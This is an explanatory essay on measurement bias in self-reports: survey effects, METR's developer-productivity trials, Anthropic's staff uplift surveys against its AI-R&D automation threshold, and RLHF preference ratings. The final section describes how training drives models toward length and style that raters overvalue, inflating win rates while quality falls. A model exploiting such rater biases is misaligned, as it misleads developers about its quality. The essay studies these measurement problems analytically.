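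*Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (Shrout et al., 2018) describes field experiments that separated these explanations by randomly varying when people gave their first report. On any given date, some participants were answering for the first time while others had answered before. Because the groups were random, they should have felt the same on average. Those answering for the first time reported more distress, a difference researchers call *initial elevation*, so at least part of the usual decline came from answering again. Some later studies have reproduced the effect only partly or not at all, so an analyst can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every first answer.

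Where the effect does occur, it distorts the first comparison most. If everyone's first rating of their stress is 0.5 too high and the later ones are accurate, stress will seem to fall by 0.5 between the first survey and the second, and the trend will be correct from then on. Dropping the first round would remove the error.

Initial elevation is unlikely to explain why more of Vella and Blincoe's engineers reported a worse experience in the second questionnaire. If it affected their complaints at all, it would have made complaints more common in the first questionnaire, so the real increase would be larger than the reported one.

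Large government surveys deal with repeated questioning by replacing part of the sample each month. The Current Population Survey, which produces the official American unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for another four. In any month, about an eighth of the households are at each of the eight interviews. Each eighth should represent the whole country and have about the same unemployment rate, but the rate is higher among households in their earlier interviews than among those in their later ones. Statisticians call this difference *rotation group bias*.

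The error that results from mixing first, second and later interviews has changed over time, even though the mix is always the same. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the gap between earlier and later interviews had grown considerably, mainly because people in their earlier interviews had become more likely, relative to those in later ones, to say that they were looking for work.

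The gap jumped after a redesign of the survey in 1994 and kept growing as more households failed to respond. Among households that completed all eight interviews, it grew only a little. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from changes in who responds at each stage, and less from any effect of repeated questions on respondents. Krueger, Mas and Niu also found no such gap in Canada and a modest, shrinking one in the United Kingdom, so repeated interviews don't necessarily produce one.

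The effect on the official trend depends on which interviews are accurate. Suppose true unemployment stays at 6%, while the gap between the first interview and the other seven grows from 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. If the first interview is right and the others are too low, the average of all eight will fall from 5.65% to 5.3%, a false improvement of about a third of a point. If the other seven are right and the first is too high, the average will rise from 6.05% to 6.1%, an error too small to matter. The gap is the same in both cases, so its size alone isn't enough to tell how far off the official trend is.

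## Developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up

METR knows of only one study, its own trial from early 2025, that asked developers how much AI had sped them up and also measured the effect on the same people. Anyone estimating how much developers exaggerate today has to extrapolate from that trial. Researchers have weighed people often enough to see whether errors in self-reported weight changed, but they have no comparable data on developers' claims about AI.

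### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes an experiment METR ran with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

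Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The raw difference was 34%, but METR adjusted it because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The measured times were also self-reports, since developers wrote down how long they spent on each task. METR checked these times against screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% using the recordings and 24% using the developers' reports. So developers could report well enough how long a task had taken, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI.

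Their forecasts still contained some information. Forecast and actual times correlated at about 0.6, and AI slowed developers down less on tasks where they expected it to save more. It did not slow them down at all on tasks with forecast savings of a third or more. The slope *b* of the straight line was therefore above zero, although the reports were much too high overall. This is mildly encouraging for trends, but it concerns differences between tasks in the same few months. A developer can know that AI is better at routine code than at reorganizing a large program without noticing how much it has improved since last year.

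Developers probably often overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in studies of developers' perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The size of the error outside METR's study is much less certain. The developers METR studied knew their projects extremely well, which left AI less to contribute, and METR warns against generalizing from them. Comparing surveys with other researchers' experiments doesn't help much either. According to METR, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so part of the difference between them could be real progress in the tools.

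### The late-2025 trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 to see how the effect of AI was changing. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence that AI saved time.

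At face value, the difference between the trials is still large. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the earlier trial and 18% less time in the later one, so developers' speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, rose by a factor of about 1.45 (1.19 ÷ 0.82) in less than a year. But the 19% is for all 16 original developers and the 18% is only for the ten who came back, and METR considers the newer data unreliable.

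The main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, so it saves 22% overall. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 5%.

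METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. So the self-reported times, which the recordings had supported in early 2025, became harder to trust as developers changed how they used AI.

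METR thinks that its newer estimates are probably too low and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much more. The benchmark itself had drifted, as official turnout may have when the ineligible population grew. If developers withheld the tasks with the largest gains more often in late 2025 than in early 2025, the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

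### Looking for a second measurement of the gap

The early-2025 trial shows how large the error in developers' estimates was at one date. Finding out whether the error has changed requires another comparison of belief and measurement. The late-2025 trial could have provided one, but METR gives no average for what developers believed afterwards and mentions only that some reported very high speedups.

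The public data don't fill the gap. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) describes a version of the early-2025 data that has two forecasts and the actual times for each task, but no estimates made afterward. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, used forecasts in the late-2025 data to look for tasks on which AI helped more. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits the earlier finding that developers have some idea of where AI helps, but the evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after seeing that larger cutoffs tended to produce larger differences.

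TFD also estimated how much the missing tasks might matter. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that their gains resembled the largest ones in the data, which gave an overall speedup of 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high values, but 20% isn't an upper limit, because a task that falls from 20 hours to two has a larger gain than any TFD assumed.

With the forecasts, an analyst could check whether the gap between expected and measured savings changed between the two trials. In early 2025 the developers forecast savings of 24% and afterward believed they had saved 20%, so an analyst could use the error in their forecasts to approximate the error in their retrospective estimates. But the withheld tasks would distort this comparison too, since they presumably had both the largest forecast savings and the largest real savings. The error in the retrospective estimates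 has been measured only once, so there is no evidence on whether it has stayed constant.

### Carrying the 2025 gap forward

In METR's survey of technical workers, the median uplift in value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. The 2025 figure relies on memory, but it agrees well with what the developers in the trial thought at the time. They forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, which means working 1 ÷ 0.76 = 1.32 times as fast, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast. The survey's respondents were mostly different people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that they hadn't revised their memories of 2025 to make the progress since then look larger.

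Someone who assumes the bias has stayed constant might try to use the trial to correct the 2x estimate. They would have to decide what exactly has stayed constant, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

One way to adjust later self-reports is to assume that the error in task time stays constant. The developers in the trial believed that their tasks had taken 0.80 times as long as they would have without AI, but the tasks had actually taken 1.19 times as long, an error of 0.39. A person who reports an uplift of 2x in 2026 believes that the work took 0.50 times as long. Adding 0.39 gives 0.89, and 1 ÷ 0.89 is an uplift of 1.12x.

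Alternatively, the error could be a constant factor. The work took 1.19 ÷ 0.80 = 1.49 times as long as developers believed, so a reported 2x speedup would be a true speedup of 2 ÷ 1.49 = 1.34x.

The error in speed could also be constant. The developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were actually working at 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 times their normal speed, an overestimate of 0.41. Subtracting 0.41 from 2x gives 1.59x.

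The same calculations turn the recalled 1.3x for 2025 into a figure between 0.86x and 0.89x.

| What stays constant | Error in early 2025 | March 2025, reported as 1.3x | March 2026, reported as 2x | 2026 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in task time | 0.39 | 0.86x | 1.12x | 1.30 |
| Factor | 1.49 | 0.87x | 1.34x | 1.54 |
| Error in speed | 0.41 | 0.89x | 1.59x | 1.79 |

The three methods give nearly the same result for 2025 because the trial measured the error then. Their results for 2026 differ because the error can't stay the same on all three scales once the true uplift has changed. One method gives 30% growth in the corrected uplift over the year, and another gives 79%.

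These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of anyone's productivity. The trial measured time, while survey respondents were asked about value. The trial covered 16 open-source developers, while more than a third of the survey's respondents were academics or PhD students. The trial's estimate of the slowdown is also very uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Using the ends of that interval, the corrected figure for 2026 could be anything from 0.92x to 1.73x, depending on the method.

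The direction of the trend is more reliable. All three methods show growth. If uplift had not actually grown, people would have had to go from overstating it by a factor of 1.49 to overstating it by a factor of about 2.29 in a year.

A constant error in task time can't last, because once AI has cut the true time to less than 0.39 of what it was, an uplift of about 2.6x, people would have to believe that their work took a negative amount of time. METR finds it plausible that errors multiply the true value, which would favor the constant factor. It also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see the public work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Such large errors at the top would be expected if errors multiply. But selecting the highest answers tends to pick out people who guessed too high, as with those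 who report 70-hour weeks, so these cases don't settle which method is right.

METR's rules for cleaning the data could also influence the trend. To find careless respondents, METR gave points for suspicious answers and removed people who had too many. Respondents got points for saying that AI's contribution had fallen between 2025 and 2026. Some people who say this are careless, but others may mean it, and removing them makes the average rise look larger. METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents, which can hardly have moved a median, but with much stricter filters the forecast for 2027 rose somewhat. A survey meant to measure a trend would do better to judge carelessness by questions unrelated to it.

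### Faster at which tasks?

When AI makes some tasks much faster, people do more of them, so "how much faster are you?" no longer has a single answer. In a note on this problem, METR distinguishes *old tasks*, which a person would do on a typical day without AI, from *new tasks*, which they would do on a typical day with AI. Uplift on either set is the time it would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable a person's output is with AI than without it, when they can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

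METR gives the example of an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so with AI they produce four documents and eight pull requests.

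The old tasks took eight hours and would now take six with AI, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33x. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 1.50x. The uplift in value is between these two figures and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x.

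In another of METR's examples, AI makes pull requests five times as fast. The three kinds of uplift then differ much more.

| Speed of pull requests with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.50x |
| 5 times as fast | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3.00x |
| Growth between the two | 25% | 58% | 100% |

Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of rearranging one's work. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it counts time saved on tasks that people would never have bothered to do without AI. METR notes that this order holds only for people who choose their tasks well and know where AI helps them. Not everyone does, since the developers in the early-2025 trial used AI even when it was slowing them down.

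Suppose the two rows describe successive years, and a survey asks about the uplift in value but people report the uplift on the tasks they now do. They will overstate the uplift in value by 0.09 in the first year and 0.76 in the second. The bias grows because the difference between the two quantities grows as AI improves, even though people are no more optimistic and misread the question in the same way both years.

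Epoch AI, a research group, had the same problem estimating how long engineers without AI would have needed to write the code for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different. METR uses the term *Cadillac task* for a task that people do only because AI lets them do it with little effort, like the researcher's small website.

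In the early-2025 trial, AI's effects on speed and value were probably close, because developers did not seem to change which tasks they did in response to AI. By late 2025, some told METR that AI agents had changed the kind of work they attempted. This is another reason to doubt a correction that applies the 2025 error in time estimates to a 2026 claim about value. In the survey, answers about speed were well above those about value, but METR had expected an even larger difference.

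An employer's gain can also differ from an individual developer's. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed records of coding, project tasks and meetings at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A developer may therefore be right about working faster but leave out the extra hours colleagues spend checking the code. If agents spread and reviewing takes up more of everyone's time, individual reports will increasingly overstate the firm's gain.

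### When respondents know about the bias

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of uplift in value of any group in the survey. Its staff know the results of the early-2025 trial, and METR suggests this may have led them to lower their answers, either closer to the truth or too far. It also suggests that they may do work where AI helps less, or be less able to switch to tasks where it helps a lot. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff are more accurate than other people.

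If knowing about the trial lowered their answers, publishing a measurement of a bias can change the bias. Suppose a survey in early 2025 found people overstating their uplift by a factor of 1.49, as in the trial, and that half of them then heard about the result and stopped overstating it. The average factor would fall to about 1.24. If true uplift rose by 20% in the meantime, a repeat of the survey would show almost no growth.

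The news affects a recalled trend differently, because people give both answers after hearing it. General caution would lower both figures and might leave the growth between them unchanged. But a respondent who remembers that the trial was about the tools of early 2025 could lower their figure for that year and leave the current one alone. For example, they might say 1x and 2x instead of 1.3x and 2x, which would raise the growth they report from 54% to 100%.

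A bias is also harder to correct when respondents know about it. Dividing the answers of METR's staff by 1.49 would be a mistake if they had already made the same adjustment themselves. A researcher could test whether this knowledge matters by telling a random half of the respondents about the trial before they answer. A difference between the halves would show that the information changes people's answers, but not which half was more accurate.

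### What a coarse scale can hide

Some self-reports of productivity have not risen. The engineers whom Vella and Blincoe followed rated their gains from AI almost the same in April 2025 as six months earlier, even though the experience of working had got worse for more of them. Most of the engineers said in the second questionnaire that AI had made them more productive, but in METR's early-2025 trial, which took place at the same time, AI slowed most developers down.

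The coarse five-point scale can exaggerate a change as well as hide one. If people answer "somewhat better" for any uplift between 1.1x and 1.5x, and "much better" for anything higher, a rise from 1.15x to 1.45x will change no answers, while a rise from 1.48x to 1.52x will change all of them. The scale also has a ceiling, so an engineer who answered "much better" in October could report a decline in April but not a further improvement. About a third of that group did give a lower rating the second time. METR's survey avoids both problems by asking for a number, though most people find that harder than choosing from a list.

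Vella and Blincoe left "productivity" undefined so that the engineers would apply their own understanding of it. Its meaning could therefore shift between questionnaires. In October, engineers who could concentrate without interruption were considerably more likely to say that their productivity had improved (a correlation of 0.49). By April the correlation had fallen to 0.20. Perhaps the engineers had begun to judge their productivity more by how much code they produced and less by how smoothly the work went. If so, the steady ratings measure different things in October and April. The evidence for this is thin, since fewer people answered in April and each topic had just one question.

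Another series comes from Atlassian, which makes software for development teams and surveys developers about their work. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved greatly in that time, so the real savings probably didn't shrink that much.

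The answers are also hard to reconcile with METR's survey. Saving ten hours in a 40-hour week means the week's work would have taken 50 hours without AI, a speedup of only 1.25x. The median respondent in METR's survey reported 3x, which would mean saving 80 hours a week. The two surveys reached different people, but respondents may also have understood the questions differently. METR asked how long the same work would have taken without AI, whereas a question about hours saved may lead people to think of time they got back. Developers who fill that time with new work still work a full week, and could truthfully say that AI saves them very little time. If more developers did this in the second year than in the first, reported savings would have fallen even as output rose.

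## Productivity surveys inside AI companies

AI companies have a particular reason to ask how much AI speeds up their staff, because if AI systems did enough of the work of building the next AI system, progress could become self-reinforcing and outpace efforts to keep it safe. Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times and published the results. The question, the sample and the statistic kept changing, so the figures are not directly comparable, even though they look like a trend.

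Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 about how its AI model, Claude, was changing their work. Later figures come from Anthropic's *system cards* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (2026). A system card describes a new model's abilities and risks. Mythos Preview is a much more capable model that only selected partners received.

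| Date | Question | Sample | Result | As uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gain from AI tools 12 months earlier | 132 engineers and researchers | Average 20% | 1.2x |
| August 2025 | Gain from Claude now | The same 132 people | Average 50% | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Gain with Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 100%, mean 220% | 2x, 3.2x |
| February 2026 | Gain with Opus 4.6 | 16 staff, not only heavy users | Median 100%, mean 152% | 2x, 2.52x |
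| April 2026 | Uplift from Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Technical staff | Geometric mean of about 4x | About 4x |

### Two answers on one form

The rise from 20% to 50% is a recalled trend, since staff gave both figures on the same form. Anthropic correctly describes it as more than a doubling of the productivity gain, but what people got done in an hour grew by only 25%, from 1.2x to 1.5x.

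Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered eight answers about productivity: "I get less done than before", no significant change, and six gains in steps of 20 percentage points up to "more than 100%". The middle of this list is a gain of about 40%. If unsure people chose answers near the middle, the reported trend would be smaller than the true one. For example, if everyone's answer lay a third of the way from their true gain to 40%, true averages of 10% and 55% would be reported as 20% and 50%.

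The survey's top answer also groups together all gains above 100%. About 14% of staff chose it for their current gain, so the average depends on what number an analyst assigns to them. Counting them as 200% instead of 110% raises the average by almost 13 percentage points. The same form would be of little use for Mythos, because a typical uplift of 4x is a gain of 300%, and most people would choose the top answer whether or not the next model helped them more.

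The question about the past covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the question about the present covered only Claude. Someone who still used another company's tool would have counted its benefit in the first answer but not the second, which makes the growth look slightly too small.

Other features of the survey probably pushed the answers up. The form began by asking for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. About half of the respondents volunteered after seeing a post on an internal channel, and the rest were the 31% who replied to a direct message. The same people answered for both dates, but those keen enough on Claude to volunteer in August 2025 may be the ones whose gains had grown the most.

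### Evidence from merged code

Anthropic has evidence besides its employees' self-reports. When its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the number of code changes each engineer merged per day rose by 67%. Anthropic says this roughly corroborates the 50% gain that employees reported.

The 50% survey figure, however, compares working with Claude to working without it, whereas the 67% rise in merged changes compares two dates, and engineers were probably already using some AI at the earlier one. The comparable survey figure is the 25% growth in uplift. Either staff underestimated their improvement, or the count of merged changes overstates it. The count probably overstates it, because staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would never have been done otherwise, and their examples included convenience tools and minor repairs.

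Usage records support the direction of the trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of about 10 to 21, and the average difficulty of its tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. These records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they show how people used Claude, not how much they gained from it.

Anthropic also argues that its staff avoid giving Claude the kinds of tasks on which AI slowed developers in METR's early-2025 trial. This is a fair reason to expect a smaller error than in the trial, but those developers could also choose when to use AI, and they still misjudged its effect.

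### Heavy users, then a wider group

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the mean gain fell from 220% to 152%, although Opus 4.6 was generally better than Opus 4.5. In November, Anthropic recruited mainly from its heaviest users of Claude Code, who each spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own work. In February, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic attributes the lower estimates to this change.

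The median was 100% both times, partly because a median is less sensitive to a few very high answers. At least one person in February reported a gain of 700%. A single answer that high contributed 44 of the mean's 152 points, and without it the mean would have been about 115%.

Samples this small are also noisy. The February answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x. If later answers vary as much, the results of two 16-person surveys would have to differ by roughly 45% before chance became an unlikely explanation.

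One of the February questions avoided most of these problems by asking about the change directly. Nobody rated the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 as larger than the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. The answers rely on memory and don't measure the size of either step, but they don't depend on who took part in November.

Anthropic also changed how it handled surprising answers. In February it asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the software around it. Five thought it probably could or already did. Some of the five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as a very low estimate of their own uplift, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

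For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic didn't follow up with respondents this time, and suspects the numbers would have fallen if it had. The published results rose from 0% to 28% between the two surveys, but the answers people gave before any follow-up went from 31% to 28%.

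Anthropic published more survey results about Mythos in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most staff did not expect Mythos to fully replace an entry-level researcher, but they rated it close to even on ambiguous week-long tasks.

### From 2.52x to 4x

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay about the Mythos survey divided the 4x for Mythos by the 2.52x reported for Opus 4.6 and concluded that Mythos was 59% better for productivity. The arithmetic is correct, but the two numbers are different kinds of average.

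The 2.52x is an arithmetic mean, but the 4x is a *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, which gives less weight to very high answers. For answers of 1.3x, 2x and 8x, the arithmetic mean is 3.77x and the geometric mean is 2.75x. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same answers, so comparing the two figures understates the increase. The geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was probably near its median of 2x, and 4x would be twice that.

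Using the same average for both models wouldn't make the figures comparable, because different people answered and may have had different comparisons in mind. Anthropic describes the Mythos figure as relative to having no AI, but gives no such baseline for Opus 4.6. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 with the previous Claude would have given a much lower number. The rise to 4x is only 25% when measured from the heavy users' mean of 3.2x for Opus 4.5. The published figures can support growth of 25%, 59% or 100%, depending on the earlier number used.

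### What the 4x refers to

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what its staff meant by 4x. He separates four meanings of uplift:

| Meaning | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How much faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger the staff would have to be to make up for losing AI |
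| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AIs | For example, the share of code that AI wrote |

Extra colleagues are less useful than faster ones, so it takes more of them to replace the same AI. Cadillac tasks, which people do with AI but nobody would do by hand, inflate estimates of how much AI speeds up current work. An AI that does 90% of the work is far less useful than making everybody ten times faster.

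Greenblatt is most interested in serial labor acceleration, which he puts at about 1.3x with Opus 4.5 and 1.55x with Mythos, an increase of 19%. He thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. He bases this partly on talking to employees and using the models himself, and calls his confidence low. These estimates are also judgments, but one person made both with the same definition in mind, which isn't true of Anthropic's figures.

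Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given figures well below those of his staff. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay quotes him saying in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Staff had reported an average gain of 50% at that earlier date. Amodei was probably describing the whole company's progress and the staff their own work, so both could be roughly right. The effect grew over time in both accounts.

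Timing may have inflated the Mythos figure. Another commenter observes that people who have just received a new model think of the tasks it has sped up and haven't yet noticed which tasks now hold them back. Similarly, in Anthropic's first weeks with Mythos, several employees credited the model with major research contributions. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. It notes that it investigated only the positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that people had underrated.

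### The doubling threshold

The size of the error matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Under the version in force when Mythos appeared, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

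By one measure, progress had already sped up that much. Anthropic combines many test results into a single capability score, which recently rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the start date chosen for the recent period. The company concluded that AI was not the main cause. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people behind the key advances, who said that AI had not helped them significantly. Those statements are also self-reports, and researchers may prefer to take the credit themselves.

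Anthropic also argues that a 4x gain in productivity doesn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that the observed uplift speeds up progress by less than 2x, and that reaching 2x would take about ten times as much uplift, or roughly 40x.

Greenblatt disagrees. He assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one-third from larger training runs, and that faster staff speed up only the work on methods. With the computing power for experiments held fixed, his estimate is:

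pace of progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3

An uplift of 4x then makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress requires an uplift of about 5.3x. He considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the uplift needed for a doubling between about 21x and 3.7x. Even 21x is well short of 40x. He allows that Anthropic may have meant 40x on a survey that reflects impressions more than a definite quantity.

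In this model, progress is about 18% faster at Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55x and 75% faster at 4x. If he believed the 4x figure, he would expect AI to match human researchers at AI development in about two and a half years instead of five. A company's reading of the survey could therefore change how long it expects to have to prepare.

A survey can rule out a danger even when respondents exaggerate. In November 2025, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.5 would pass its survey test if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and their median uplift was below 3x. If people who exaggerate report less than 3x, the true uplift is even lower. This reasoning fails when reports exceed the limit, because someone then has to estimate how large the exaggeration is. The Mythos figure of 4x would probably have exceeded the 3x limit, but Anthropic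 had stopped setting a numerical limit by the time of Opus 4.6.

For Mythos, Anthropic relied mainly on a senior official's judgment that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially experienced ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic (2026) later found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview, and in its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

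### What a comparable series would need

A usable series of surveys would use a single definition of uplift, written out in full, that always compares working with AI to working without it. Greenblatt wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Respondents should give a number instead of picking a range. They should also answer at about the same time after each model's release, so that early excitement affects every survey similarly.

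The company should choose its respondents by the same rule each time, and ask the same people again where it can. With 100 people instead of 16, and answers as spread out as those for Opus 4.6, a change of about 15% would be large enough to distinguish from chance. Repeated answers from the same people would probably reduce the noise further. The company should also publish both the median and the geometric mean every time, so that readers don't have to compare different kinds of average.

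Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. This should give a better estimate of the level. Either group would work for measuring the trend, but switching between them would repeat the problem of February 2026. He also suggests that an outside organization run the surveys and use the same method at several AI companies. It could record who gave which answer without showing their employer, which would reduce the pressure to flatter the product.

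Some changes to a survey are unavoidable, because staff leave and questions turn out to be unclear. The company can then use the old and new methods side by side once. If Anthropic had surveyed both its heaviest users and a wider group about Opus 4.6, the heavy users' answers would have been comparable with those from November, and the wider group's answers could have started a new series.

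## Human preference ratings in the training of language models

AI companies also ask people which of two model answers is better, and use these choices both to train new models and to show that the new models beat the old ones. Training creates a problem that staff surveys don't have, because it changes the answers in whatever way people reward. A trend in the ratings can therefore be wrong even if people's tastes never change.

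### How people's choices train a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't make it good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a model that had to complete a sentence about who was president in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush but then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

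Developers teach models to give useful replies through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators, choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate *reward model* on many such choices to score answers by predicting what raters prefer. They then have the language model write answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely, usually while limiting how far it can move from its original behavior.

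According to the textbook, style is the most compelling way to understand what RLHF does. Developers want to improve style, but raters can mistake it for quality.

### Which biases cancel

Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and games. It gives each answer a score and turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater will choose answer A over answer B:

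chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if it scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. A's score minus B's is the *log-odds* of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's.

Suppose a generous rater thinks every answer is one point better than it is. If two answers deserve scores of A and B, the rater sees a gap of (A + 1) − (B + 1), which is still A − B. Comparisons therefore avoid one of the problems with ratings from 0 to 10. If raters become stricter about all answers equally, their ratings will fall, but their choices between two answers will stay the same.

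The disadvantage of comparisons is that they don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the choices between them unchanged. If every model improves equally, each will still win half its comparisons with the others. A company that wants to see a trend has to compare each new model with the same older model.

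A bias also fails to cancel if it depends on something that differs between the two answers, such as length. Suppose every 100 extra words add 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of being preferred, regardless of content. An answer 300 words longer than an equally good one then has log-odds of 0.6 and wins about 65% of comparisons.

Suppose a company trains three versions of a model on these raters' choices and compares each version with the same baseline. Quality in this example is also measured in log-odds.

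| Version | Extra words | Quality compared with baseline | Gap | Win rate | Win rate without length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 300 | 0 | 0.6 | 65% | 50% |
| Third | 600 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 71% | 43% |

The win rate rises from 50% to 71% even though the third version is worse than the first. Each rater values an extra 100 words exactly as much as before, and the same raters could have judged all three versions. The bias grows because the answers get longer. This resembles composition change, except that training selects for the answers that raters overvalue most.

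### Do raters favor length?

The best-known source of public comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site ranks the models using the Bradley-Terry model. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, estimated how much style affected the votes. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with only 0.02 to 0.03 for lists, headers and bold text. If LMSYS measured length in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes, other things being equal.

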